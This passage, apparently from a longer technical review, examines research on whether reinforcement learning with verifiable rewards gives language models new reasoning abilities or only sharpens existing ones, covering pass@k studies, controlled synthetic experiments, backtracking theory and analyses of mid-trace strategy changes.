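In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 base models with versions that other teams had trained by RLVR, including some from *SimpleRL-Zoo*. They tested both versions on six mathematics benchmarks, using the same prompt with no worked examples. They drew 128 answers per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 per problem on two small contests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

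With one sample per problem, the trained models scored higher than the base models. The base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples and stayed ahead. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 samples. The pattern was the same on programming and visual problems, although the starting models there had already been fine-tuned.

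The trained models also solved few problems that the base models had missed. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Of 51 programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of those. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find right answers in fewer attempts, but that its reasoning stays within what the base model can already do.

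Yue and colleagues also tracked Qwen2.5-7B through training. After 450 steps of GRPO, its pass@1 on held-out competition problems had risen from 10.2 to 28.3 percent, while its pass@256 had fallen from 69.1 to 63.9 percent. But when they compared six training algorithms, all six trained models finished slightly above the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256. Zeng and colleagues' Mistral-Small-24B, which Yue and colleagues did not test, also stayed ahead of its base model at large k.

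The measure can detect gains from training. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's traces scored well above its base model at every k, which Yue and colleagues attribute to reasoning patterns learned from R1.

Their further claim, that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning paths, rests partly on perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low for text that a model predicts well. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own lower-perplexity answers. But the base model could still be very unlikely to produce a text with low perplexity, because an average can hide one decisive step. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 1.20, and we replace one token with another that has a one-in-a-million probability under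 the base model. The log-perplexity rises by at most 13.8 / 1,000, which raises the perplexity to only about 1.22.

### Right answers by luck

Pass@k also counts correct guesses, which matter at large k. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone picking numbers at random would get the right answer within 1,024 attempts on 64 percent of problems, and within 8,192 attempts on more than 99.9 percent. Models don't guess like this, but an AIME score at such large k is weak evidence of reasoning.

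To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the correct responses to the hardest problems each model solved. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, excluding one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. The programming results are also evidence against luck, because a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests. Luck probably doesn't explain the crossing, though the hand-checked samples are small.

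One of the two Qwen2.5-7B answers that they print as examples of correct reasoning is right by luck. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model first gets a negative number, writes that "there is an error in our calculations" and starts again. Its second attempt ends in an impossible equation, so it tries once more and gets 73, which is right. But this time it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts the second total from the first. The base model notices twice that something is wrong but never finds the faulty sum. The example is rather good evidence that base models check their work, but poor evidence that they already have the solution.

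### What "never sampled" can mean

There is also a theoretical argument that RLVR can't take a model beyond its base model. A model's support for a given question is the set of answers to which it gives a nonzero probability. The reward acts only on answers the model samples, so RLVR can never strengthen an answer outside the support. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) ask how far this limit holds in practice.

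Wu and colleagues point out that a language model assigns some probability to every finite text. Taken strictly, then, the argument rules nothing out, and "absent from the base model" can only mean unlikely to appear within some number of samples.

If a single sample is right with probability s, the chance that n samples include at least one right answer is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If a base model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a particular solution in each sample, the chance that it appears within 1,024 samples is about 0.1 percent, so a researcher would almost certainly record the problem as one the base model can't solve. If training raises the probability per sample to one in a thousand, the chance of seeing the solution within 1,024 samples rises to 64 percent. This would look like a new ability, although training has only made the model a thousand times more likely to write a solution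 it could already write.

If the model gives 16 answers each time the question comes up, the solution would appear only about once in 62,500 rounds. The increase would therefore have to come from training on other problems, for instance because the solution uses steps that also occur in easier ones.

### Longer training

ProRL (2025), the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues, argues that RLVR does expand what a model can solve if it runs for long enough. ProRL extends GRPO with several measures to keep the model exploring. For example, it periodically resets the reference copy that the model is penalised for drifting from. Four of ProRL's eight authors also worked on *The Invisible Leash*, which tests the resulting models again.

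For each problem, Wu and colleagues recorded whether the model produced at least one right answer before and after training. They allowed up to 8,192 samples on mathematics problems and 2,048 on most others, with smaller limits for some models.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Solved neither time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
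| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, though by only seven problems for the 14-billion-parameter model. Some benchmarks also left little room for improvement. ProRL's starting model already solved 99.6 percent of MATH-500 when given 8,192 attempts.

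ProRL did better on logic puzzles. On one graph-colouring task, it was right 96 percent of the time on the first attempt, compared with 12 percent for its starting model, but both solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28 percent on the first attempt and the starting model 4 percent, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL reached only 30 percent and the starting model 40 percent. On three other tasks, including a harder version of graph colouring, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. Wu and colleagues suggest that the starting model could do the individual steps of these puzzles but rarely got all of them right in one answer.

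They also had to correct for format. The starting model often gave a right answer that the automatic check rejected, for example because it wrote a fraction in different notation. ProRL had trained on the same collection of puzzles and mostly followed the expected format. Without the correction, some of its lead would have come from formatting its answers correctly.

ProRL starts from a small Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's traces, not from a base model in the usual sense. The model had therefore learned to write checks and second attempts before the reinforcement learning began, so even a clear gain from ProRL would not show that RLVR can create those behaviours.

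### Problems gained and problems lost

A model can learn to solve new problems while its total falls, if it loses more problems than it gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that standard RLVR makes this likely. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts on average, its chance of solving it within 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers more alike and lose rare solutions to other problems. Most updates go to problems that, like this one, the model can already solve within 256 attempts.

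Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes through the MATH training problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

They also tracked 976 problems from three benchmarks outside the training data. The base model had failed 265 of them in all 256 attempts. After two training passes, the model solved 70 of those 265 at least once. After 20 passes, it solved 38 of the 265 but failed on 152 problems that the base model had solved.

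Some of these gains would have appeared without any training. The 265 problems are those on which the base model had no success in one set of samples, and a second set from the same model would include a few right answers by chance. Chen and colleagues provide a test for this. If a problem had no right answers among the first 256 and c among the second, and the model had not changed, the probability that all c would fall in the second set is

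C(256, c) / C(512, c)

This is 50 percent for one right answer and about 3 percent for five. Only 3 of the 38 gained problems had five or more right answers after training, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had five or more before it. The losses are therefore much better established than the gains.

In another experiment, they updated the model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed. GRPO provides no training signal from such a group. Their method instead gives every wrong answer a reward of −1 regardless of the rest of the group, which makes the sampled mistakes less likely and all other outputs more likely overall. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks they report, whereas training on problems with more successes tended to lower it. But a model often fails eight times in a row on problems it sometimes solves, so the base model could probably have solved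 many of these problems with more attempts. The experiment is therefore better evidence that RLVR need not narrow the range of problems a model can solve than that it adds abilities.

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) propose a different cause for the losses, primacy bias, which is a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first. They divided MATH problems by how often a trained model solved them, then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the easy part, the hard part or the full set.

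| Training problems | OlympiadBench, pass@128 (%) | Minerva, pass@128 (%) | MATH-500, pass@128 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Full set | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems avoided most of the loss but added very little. When Nguyen and colleagues extended this training from 512 to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell because the model stopped solving some problems it had solved before. But pass@128 kept rising on problems the starting model had never solved. Chance success on resampling is a less likely explanation here, since training on the full set gave no comparable rise on the same problems.

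They reproduced the trade-off in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They pretrained it on data in which some digits were rare, then used GRPO to train it on the rare digits. At first, this increased the share of test images the network classified correctly at least once in k attempts, but the share later fell as the network got worse at recognising the common digits. This may explain why ProRL did best on unfamiliar puzzles, where the starting model had little ability to lose.

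Their measurements of language models fit the amplification view. They estimated what each trained model would do if training had only made small, linear adjustments to its starting point. The estimate was very close to the actual model for RLVR but far off for supervised fine-tuning. RLVR also changed the models' internal features much less than supervised fine-tuning did. But small adjustments to existing features can still add up to a large change in behaviour over a long trace.

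### Help from a teacher

The largest gains at high k come from a method that combines reinforcement learning with imitation. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first sampled 256 answers per training problem to find problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve. They trained the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, then applied GRPO on a range of problems chosen for difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times.

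The new method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three benchmarks, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Models trained with the new method solved the problem in 226 of the 538 cases where the starting model had failed, but they could no longer solve about 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

But the starting scores are suspiciously low. One of the five models, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a version of R1, solved only 16.7 percent of AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts. With the same number of attempts, Wu and colleagues measured 83.3 percent for an R1-distilled model less than a fifth of its size. Perhaps many answers hit a length limit or were in the wrong format. If so, part of the gain may come from fixing those problems. Some scores also differ between the main results and the appendix. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2025,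 pass@256 after training is 63.3 percent in one place and 53.3 percent in the other, and the lower figure would mean no gain.

Cai and colleagues compare the starting model, ordinary RLVR and the full method, so their results don't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of the reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model raises pass@k at every k. The curriculum results are good evidence that a few dozen solutions can start the process, but those solutions came from outside the model.

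### Sharpening and discovery

In a blog post, Setlur and Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University argue that RLVR can do two things. In sharpening, the model finds a successful answer by chance, becomes more likely to repeat it, and so is rewarded for it again. In discovery, the model learns to chain skills it already has, such as attempting a solution, checking it and revising it, into traces much longer than the base model normally writes. Discovery works best if the model is better at checking answers than at producing them, because each extra round then improves its chances, and the reward favours longer chains.

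They expect sharpening when training allows fewer than about 8,000 tokens per answer and uses a narrow set of problems. The experiments with the clearest losses used roughly those conditions. Yue and colleagues' own training runs used 2,000 problems and at most 8,192 tokens per answer, and Chen and colleagues allowed only 3,072. These results may therefore be weak evidence about R1-Zero's much longer traces.

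A small calculation suggests why the amplification and new-ability views are so hard to separate here. Suppose a problem takes six rounds of checking and revising, and the base model goes on to a useful next round one time in ten. It then completes all six with a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If training raises the rate for each round to nine in ten, the probability of completing all six becomes 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. Training has amplified each round by making it nine times more likely, but the result can look like a new ability because the model now completes, more often than not, a procedure that 1,024 samples from the base model would almost never contain.

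Yet a higher pass@k would not show that checking caused the improvement. Cai and colleagues instructed the teacher to include a check halfway through each solution and a brief look at an alternative method. The model trained on these solutions may have picked up those habits, or it may have learned some mathematics.

A lower pass@k doesn't show that checking is useless either. ProRL's token choices became more varied during training, but its final answers became much less varied, which leaves fewer chances to find a right answer in a large sample. Checking could even contribute to this loss of variety, because a model that rechecks until it settles on the most plausible answer will tend to give that answer every time. If that answer is wrong, 256 attempts are hardly better than one. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's,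 it recovered only a little and still fell short at large k, so cautious sampling doesn't fully explain the loss of variety.

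## Experiments where everything the model learned is known

Some researchers generate a model's pretraining data themselves so that they know exactly what it contains. They do this because sampling alone can't show that a base model lacks a strategy. Developers also seldom publish their training data, and nobody could search trillions of tokens for every possible wording of a self-check. If a program writes every line of the data by applying exactly one rule, the model has never seen two rules applied in one line. If it starts to apply two at once after reinforcement learning, it can't have copied this from the data, though it may occasionally have applied two by mistake before that training.

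### Rewriting strings of letters

Abdulsalam and colleagues ran such an experiment with an artificial language of 20 letters. Each letter has one to three possible replacements, which are strings of two to six letters. In one version, "a" can become "qs", "q" can become "nd" and "s" can become "iq". Replacing a letter with one of its strings is an expansion, and the reverse is a contraction. They pretrained a small 12-layer model on random chains of these rewrites. The chains have no target, and each line applies one rule.

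For the reinforcement learning, a program takes one letter and expands it several times. The model sees only the resulting word and the letter it has to get back to. Given "ndiq" and the target "a", it could write "qiq", then "qs", then "a". It earns a reward of 1 if each line starts from the previous line's result and the last line ends on the target, and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on whether the rewrites obey the rules.

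The model can write at most 256 tokens. A solution with one rule per line fits within that limit only on the easiest of the five levels, so on the other four the model has to do more in each line.

A program can sort every contraction the model writes into one of four classes. A primitive contraction applies one rule. A macro contraction combines steps that depend on each other, as when "bae" becomes "a" in one line because "ae" contracts to "c" and then "bc" contracts to "a". A parallel contraction combines steps in separate parts of the word. A spurious contraction doesn't follow from the rules at all.

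For example, reducing the word "jaocniqgda" to "t" takes five primitive contractions, passing through "ciqgda", "csgda", "csja" and "ka". The first three contractions affect separate parts of the word, so one parallel step can go straight to "csja", and a macro can go from there to "t". This takes two lines instead of five.

The pretrained model solved none of the 16 problems at either of the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. With at least 16,384 failures per level, its average success rate there was probably below one in 5,000. After GRPO, the model solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts. During training, it first became better at primitive contractions. Macros began increasing around iteration 5,000 and overtook primitive contractions around iteration 12,500. Wang and colleagues had proposed that large models also learn reliable low-level steps first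 and strategy later. The model presumably learned its first macros on easier problems, since groups of attempts without a right answer provide no training signal.

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its own successful answers. Rejection fine-tuning worked well early on but then levelled off, and the model wrote many spurious contractions. Their formula for the pressure on a feature explains the difference. Suppose two of four answers are right, and a spurious contraction occurs in one of the right answers and in both wrong ones. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the right answers, half of which contain the spurious step, so the model learns to write it. Under GRPO the total pressure on the step is √(2 × 2) × (1/2 − 2/2) = −1, so it becomes rarer. For a macro that occurs in both right answers and neither wrong one, the pressure is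 +2.

The paper shows that the two methods would push the model in the same direction given unlimited samples and very small updates, which explains why imitation does well at first. The comparison with failures also doesn't rule out every invalid jump. One that reliably landed on the target letter would earn the reward, so GRPO would reinforce it.

The researchers then varied ρ, a weight that sets how strongly the program generating the pretraining data prefers contractions. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, all otherwise equally likely, the program contracts with probability 1/4 for ρ = 1 and 4/7 for ρ = 4, the value in the main experiment. A higher ρ produces more contractions and longer runs of them. Models pretrained with a low ρ never reliably developed macros or parallel steps. To separate the two effects, the researchers made a dataset with about as many contractions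 as for ρ = 2 but shorter runs of them. A model pretrained on it behaved much like the one for ρ = 1, so the runs mattered more than the overall number. If the same is true of checking, the frequency of checks in web text may be a poor guide to what abilities training can develop from them.

Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning builds procedures from weak ingredients. A supporter of the amplification view could reply that a macro is just a familiar chain with the middle line left out, and the data fit both descriptions. The results are harder to reconcile with the stronger claim, associated with Yue and colleagues, that the base model could already produce the trained model's complete solutions.

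The experiment is only indirect evidence about self-verification or backtracking, because macros and parallel steps don't check anything. The token limit also forces the model to take shortcuts, whereas R1-Zero had room to write more and did.

### Boolean circuits

In the letter language, each macro is a fixed string that a model could memorise. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, on simplifying logic circuits, with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model about a hundred times larger. A circuit is a list of gates, such as g₁ = B ⊕ B and g₂ = A ⊕ g₁. The symbol ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is true", so B ⊕ B is always false and the circuit reduces to A. A primitive solution removes one gate per line, while a macro goes from A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) to A in one step.

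Qwen's earlier training certainly included logic gates, so the researchers replaced the gates' names with meaningless tokens. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model what the tokens meant and how to remove single gates, but showed it none of the macros they later analysed. They then applied GRPO with a reward for the final answer and a limit of 128 tokens.

Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose primitive solutions fit within the limit, but hardly any of the longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts, it solved 27 of 40 circuits whose primitive solutions were one line too long, 20 of 40 at two lines too long, 6 of 40 at three and 4 of 40 at four. All these solutions contained a valid macro, and a program found no invalid steps in them.

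The researchers changed the variable names from problem to problem, so the model could not succeed by memorising strings. They counted how often it applied each macro correctly on the test circuits where that macro could be used. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".

| Macro | Required during reinforcement learning | Applied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
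| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The third macro is the best evidence that the model learned an operation it can reuse. But it closely resembles the first two, because in all three, part of the expression has a constant value and drops out. The fourth works differently, and the model never used it.

With Qwen, the researchers no longer know everything the model has learned. The model could have recognised the gates behind the new names and recalled simplifications from pretraining. The fourth macro is some evidence against this, because it is the absorption law, a textbook rule, and a model recalling such rules might well have used it too.

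### Composing known functions

Many reasoning tasks require a model to combine skills it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to do this. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". First they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct work through examples with the definitions in view. Then they fine-tuned it on its correct answers with the definitions removed, so that it had to learn what each name stood for.

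In the second stage, the model had to work out nested calls such as func_2(func_16(x)) without seeing the functions' definitions. The level of a problem is the number of functions in it. The researchers trained the model on combinations of some functions and tested it on combinations of others.

| Second-stage training | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25 | Near 0 |
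| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15 | At most 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 |

Reinforcement learning on pairs also raised accuracy on Level 4 from 1 to about 15 percent, although the model never trained on more than two functions at once. With more samples, the gap between the trained model and its starting point shrank on Levels 1 and 2, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but grew on the harder levels. At Level 5, a model trained on both single functions and pairs led by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. Yuan and colleagues argue that this kind of gain does not show up on benchmarks full of problems the base model can already solve.

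The model's mistakes also changed. On Level 3 problems, the starting model mostly ignored or misread the nesting. After reinforcement learning on pairs, it never ignored the nesting, and its main failure was getting a single function wrong. Handling nesting is closer to one of the disputed behaviours than macros are, because working out the inner function first is a simple form of decomposition.

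The skill carried over to Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues used. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown by fine-tuning solved about 17 percent of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on nested string functions, with none on Countdown, it solved 35 percent. A model without the basics failed completely. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown itself and treated each part of an expression as a reusable subtask. The models then solved puzzles that needed arrangements of subtasks not seen in training. They learned shallow, balanced expressions before deep ones and stayed weak on expressions nested mostly on the right.

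Abdulsalam and colleagues object that a large pretrained model may already have learned to compose functions, and nested function calls are common in computer code. The first stage, fine-tuning on about 116,000 examples with one function each, may even have hidden this ability by teaching the model to expect only one. Reinforcement learning would then have partly restored it. Testing the original Llama on nested functions, with the definitions provided, would help settle whether it could already compose them.

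Later experiments also found that practising single skills isn't enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills carries over much less to combined tasks. But two other studies found that reinforcement learning did not create the ability to combine skills. In one, *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026), models learned to combine programming operations through supervised fine-tuning on a few well-chosen examples. Reinforcement learning then preserved this ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

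The other study, *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), used arithmetic modulo 11 with scrambled names for the numbers. When the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct included two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the model's skill to problems with three to five parts. Without those problems, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could solve each kind of part separately. The researchers describe this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

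The results may conflict because the two studies started at different difficulties. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their model could sometimes solve, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with three or more parts. With only 11 possible answers, eight random guesses include a right one about half the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model may therefore have got most of its early rewards by luck, which would teach it nothing about combining steps.

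### Choosing a strategy

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' main experiment supports the amplification view more directly. Some problems give a number and a list of operations and ask for the result, which suits working forwards through the operations. Others give the result and ask for the original number, which suits undoing the operations from last to first. The researchers taught the model one or both strategies on problems with two to five operations, then trained it with GRPO on problems with six to nine. The table shows accuracy on these longer problems before and after GRPO.

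| Strategies taught | Find the result (%) | Find the original number (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1 → 99.3 | 10.7 → 11.0 |
| Backward only | 11.9 → 11.6 | 38.9 → 96.0 |
| Both | 64.3 → 97.1 | 27.1 → 94.1 |

Random guessing would score about 9 percent, and a model with only the unsuitable strategy scored barely higher, both before and after training. It never learned the other strategy. The model with both strategies chose between them at random before training, but quickly learned which to use where. When 90 percent of the training problems suited forward reasoning, about 90 percent of its answers used forward reasoning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that backtracking likewise became more common in models like R1 because they learned during training which problems it helps with.

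However, these runs lasted only 500 to 1,000 steps. In the letter language, macros didn't begin to increase until around iteration 5,000. The two counts aren't directly comparable, but a short run could easily miss a strategy that forms slowly.

A model can also learn a good strategy and then fail to use it where it matters. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a function's code and an output string, and asked for two different inputs that produce that output. A model can derive the inputs' digits from the code, or guess whole strings and test them. After reinforcement learning, the model derived its answers in 85 percent of traces and scored about 90 percent, even on functions not in the training data.

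On three of four harder test sets, the model used derivation less than half the time. On the hardest set, where input and output had different lengths, its accuracy fell to 6 percent. In most failures it kept listing candidates until it ran out of tokens. Over three runs, it averaged 48 percent derivation and 5 percent accuracy on this set. Adding training problems that have exactly one solution, where guessing rarely works, raised average derivation to 93 percent and average accuracy to 22 percent. Choosing the right strategy helped, but the model still got most answers wrong. When the training mixture had even more one-solution problems, the model used derivation more often but was less accurate, because it made more mistakes in carrying it out.

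Pang and Wang attribute the benefit of derivation to how much each step narrows the search. There are 100,000 five-digit strings, so finding the one correct string takes log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6, bits of information. Deriving one digit supplies log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, while ruling out one wrong string supplies about 0.00001. As this account predicts, the model derived more often when the limit on answer length during training was cut from about 8,000 to 5,000 tokens.

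They also prove that, over large groups, GRPO's average update favours each token according to how much it raises the chance of success. A "let me verify" that changes nothing therefore gets no lasting reinforcement of its own, though it can still become more common if it appears alongside careful work. The result is only approximate for small groups.

### Learning to turn back

Wei and Kim (2026) analyze backtracking mathematically in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*. They represent reasoning as a walk through a graph. W branches lead from a fork to W end points, one of which is the target. Each branch passes through K "diamonds", each a pair of points joined by L parallel edges. The model is just a table of probabilities for the next move, which depend only on the edge it has just crossed and the direction in which it crossed it. After pretraining, all available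 moves are equally likely.

Suppose L is 5 and the model has reached a wrong end point. To get back to the fork, it has to cross every diamond in reverse. When it enters a diamond from the far side, it can cross back by any of five edges or turn round, so it keeps retreating with probability 5/6. After it crosses, one edge leads on towards the fork and five lead back into the diamond, so it keeps retreating with probability 1/6. With 15 diamonds, the chance of an uninterrupted retreat is (5/6 × 1/6)¹⁵, or about one in 7 trillion.

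Supervised fine-tuning on shortest paths doesn't change these odds, because a shortest path never contains a retreat. It also makes retreating harder, because the model learns to always go forward. If it turns round during a retreat, it goes all the way back to the dead end. Wei and Kim prove that the expected number of steps to the target then grows in proportion to W × Lᴷ. With 15 branches of 15 diamonds each, the model would need on the order of hundreds of billions of steps.

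In RLVR the model trains on its own walks, including those that enter the wrong branch. With a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for length, it learns to keep retreating once it has started. The number of steps then grows only as W × K, and in a simulation with the same 15 branches it settled at 900 steps. Fine-tuning another model on the trained model's walks works about as well. Imitation can therefore teach backtracking if the examples include dead ends, which fits the finding by Gandhi and colleagues that priming Llama with wrong solutions worked.

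Training made each backward move at most six times as likely, but the gains multiply over successive moves, as they do over repeated rounds of checking. A straight retreat, made up only of backward moves, therefore went from practically impossible to almost certain.

A model trained to imitate shortest paths takes an enormous number of steps because it has no memory. If a separate program stops it from crossing the same edge twice in the same direction, the number of steps falls to the order of W × K × L. A language model can read its own trace to see what it has already tried, so imitating shortest paths would probably put it at much less of a disadvantage too. The reward is also more helpful than R1-Zero's, which had no length penalty.

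The biggest difference from real reasoning is that Wei and Kim's model never has to detect a mistake. At a dead end the only possible move is back, and an outside check stops the walk when it reaches the target. A model halfway through a proof has to determine for itself whether its approach has failed, and the theory doesn't cover how it might learn to do that.

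## Do checking and backtracking improve answers?

A model that checks its own work can reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Without a count of the right answers it changed to wrong ones, examples of errors it caught are therefore weak evidence that checking helps.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Confident First, Reflective Second*, give a simple formula for the balance. Let a be the accuracy of the model's first answers, ρ the share of wrong first answers that revision repairs, and δ the share of right ones that it breaks. Revision then changes accuracy by

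ρ(1 − a) − δa

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 500 right. It then picks 20 percent of its answers at random and replaces each with a new guess that is right half the time. Of the 100 wrong answers it picks, 50 become right, and of the 100 right ones, 50 become wrong. That is 10 percent of all the wrong answers and 10 percent of all the right ones, and accuracy stays at 50 percent. But in 50 traces the model switches from a wrong answer to the right one, and a paper could use any of these as an example of self-correction.

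Revising answers at random doesn't raise accuracy if the new answers are no better than the old ones. To improve without better guesses, a model has to replace its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Suppose its original answers and its new guesses are both 50 percent accurate, and it replaces 40 percent of the wrong answers and 10 percent of the right ones. It then repairs 20 percent of the wrong answers (ρ = 0.2) and breaks 5 percent of the right ones (δ = 0.05), so accuracy rises by 7.5 points. Improving through revision gets harder as the model gets better, because there are fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to break. At 90 percent accuracy, revision raises accuracy only if the repair rate is more than nine times the break rate.

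### Changes of strategy in a million traces

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested whether changing strategy in mid-trace goes with better answers. They trained models with GRPO on cryptic crossword clues, mathematics problems and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way to free a target car. From each saved checkpoint they sampled eight answers per problem at each of four temperatures, which gave more than a million traces.

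Their judge found a change of strategy in 6.31 percent of all traces. In their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.57 percent of traces with such a change were right, compared with 16.44 percent of traces without one. The changes did not become more common or more helpful during training. Only 1.79 percent of samples met their full definition of an "aha moment". They conclude that changes of strategy are "symptoms of unstable inference behavior" and not a way for the model to correct itself.

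The low count of "aha moments" is evidence against sudden insight, but only weak evidence about whether models have useful habits of changing strategy. The definition requires that earlier checkpoints rarely changed strategy to good effect, so a model that had done so from the start would not qualify.

The comparison of 2.57 with 16.44 percent is also misleading, as the separate results for each task show.

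| Task (main model) | Traces with a change of strategy (%) | Accuracy with a change (%) | Accuracy without (%) | Difference within the same problem (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2 | 20.1 | 9.6 | +3.3 (not significant) |
| Mathematics | 2.6 | 14.4 | 32.7 | −8.3 |
| Rush Hour | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.02 | about 0 |

About 83 percent of the main model's changes of strategy occurred in Rush Hour puzzles, which it almost never solved, whether or not it changed strategy. Without Rush Hour, traces with a change of strategy are right 15.0 percent of the time, and the others 27.9 percent. The gap is still about 13 points, but the first rate is now about half the second, compared with a sixth when Rush Hour is included.

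Much of the remaining gap comes from differences in difficulty between problems. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces on the same problem, the gap in mathematics shrank from 18 points to 8. In crosswords, traces with a change had looked twice as accurate, but the advantage that remained in this comparison could be due to chance. It also depended on temperature, and at 0.7, the highest setting, traces with a change did slightly worse in crosswords too.

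Even the 8 points don't show that changing strategy does harm, because a model is presumably more likely to change strategy after a bad start. Suppose a model makes 200 attempts at one problem. Of the 100 that start well, all keep their strategy and 60 reach the right answer. Of the 100 that start badly, 50 keep their strategy and 5 of those reach the right answer, while the other 50 change strategy and 10 of those do. Changing strategy doubles the chance of success after a bad start, but only 20 percent of the attempts with a change are right, compared with 43 percent of those without one.

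Another of their results fits this explanation. Among the fifth of mathematics traces in which the model was least certain of its next tokens, traces with a change of strategy did not do significantly worse than traces without one on the same problem. Perhaps most traces in this group had started badly, which would make the comparison fairer.

Training also improved the main model only slightly. Its accuracy in mathematics rose from 31 to 35 percent, and it solved three more crossword clues out of 130. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about models such as R1-Zero, which improved far more. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were also less accurate in mathematics when a trace included a change of strategy, but those figures are not adjusted for problem difficulty.

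d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested DeepSeek-R1 as well, with results that are hard to use. R1 solved only about half of the MATH-500 problems in their test, although it solved 92 percent in Silver and colleagues' experiment, so a length limit or a formatting problem may have cut many answers short. The share of its traces with a change of strategy is 4.96 percent in one of their tables and at most 0.25 percent in their text.

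### Asking for a second attempt

In a further experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro made the main model reconsider every answer by querying it again with the added cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy in mathematics rose by 8.41 points. The gain was larger where the model had been uncertain on its first attempt.

Their counts of repaired and broken answers make it possible to apply the formula.

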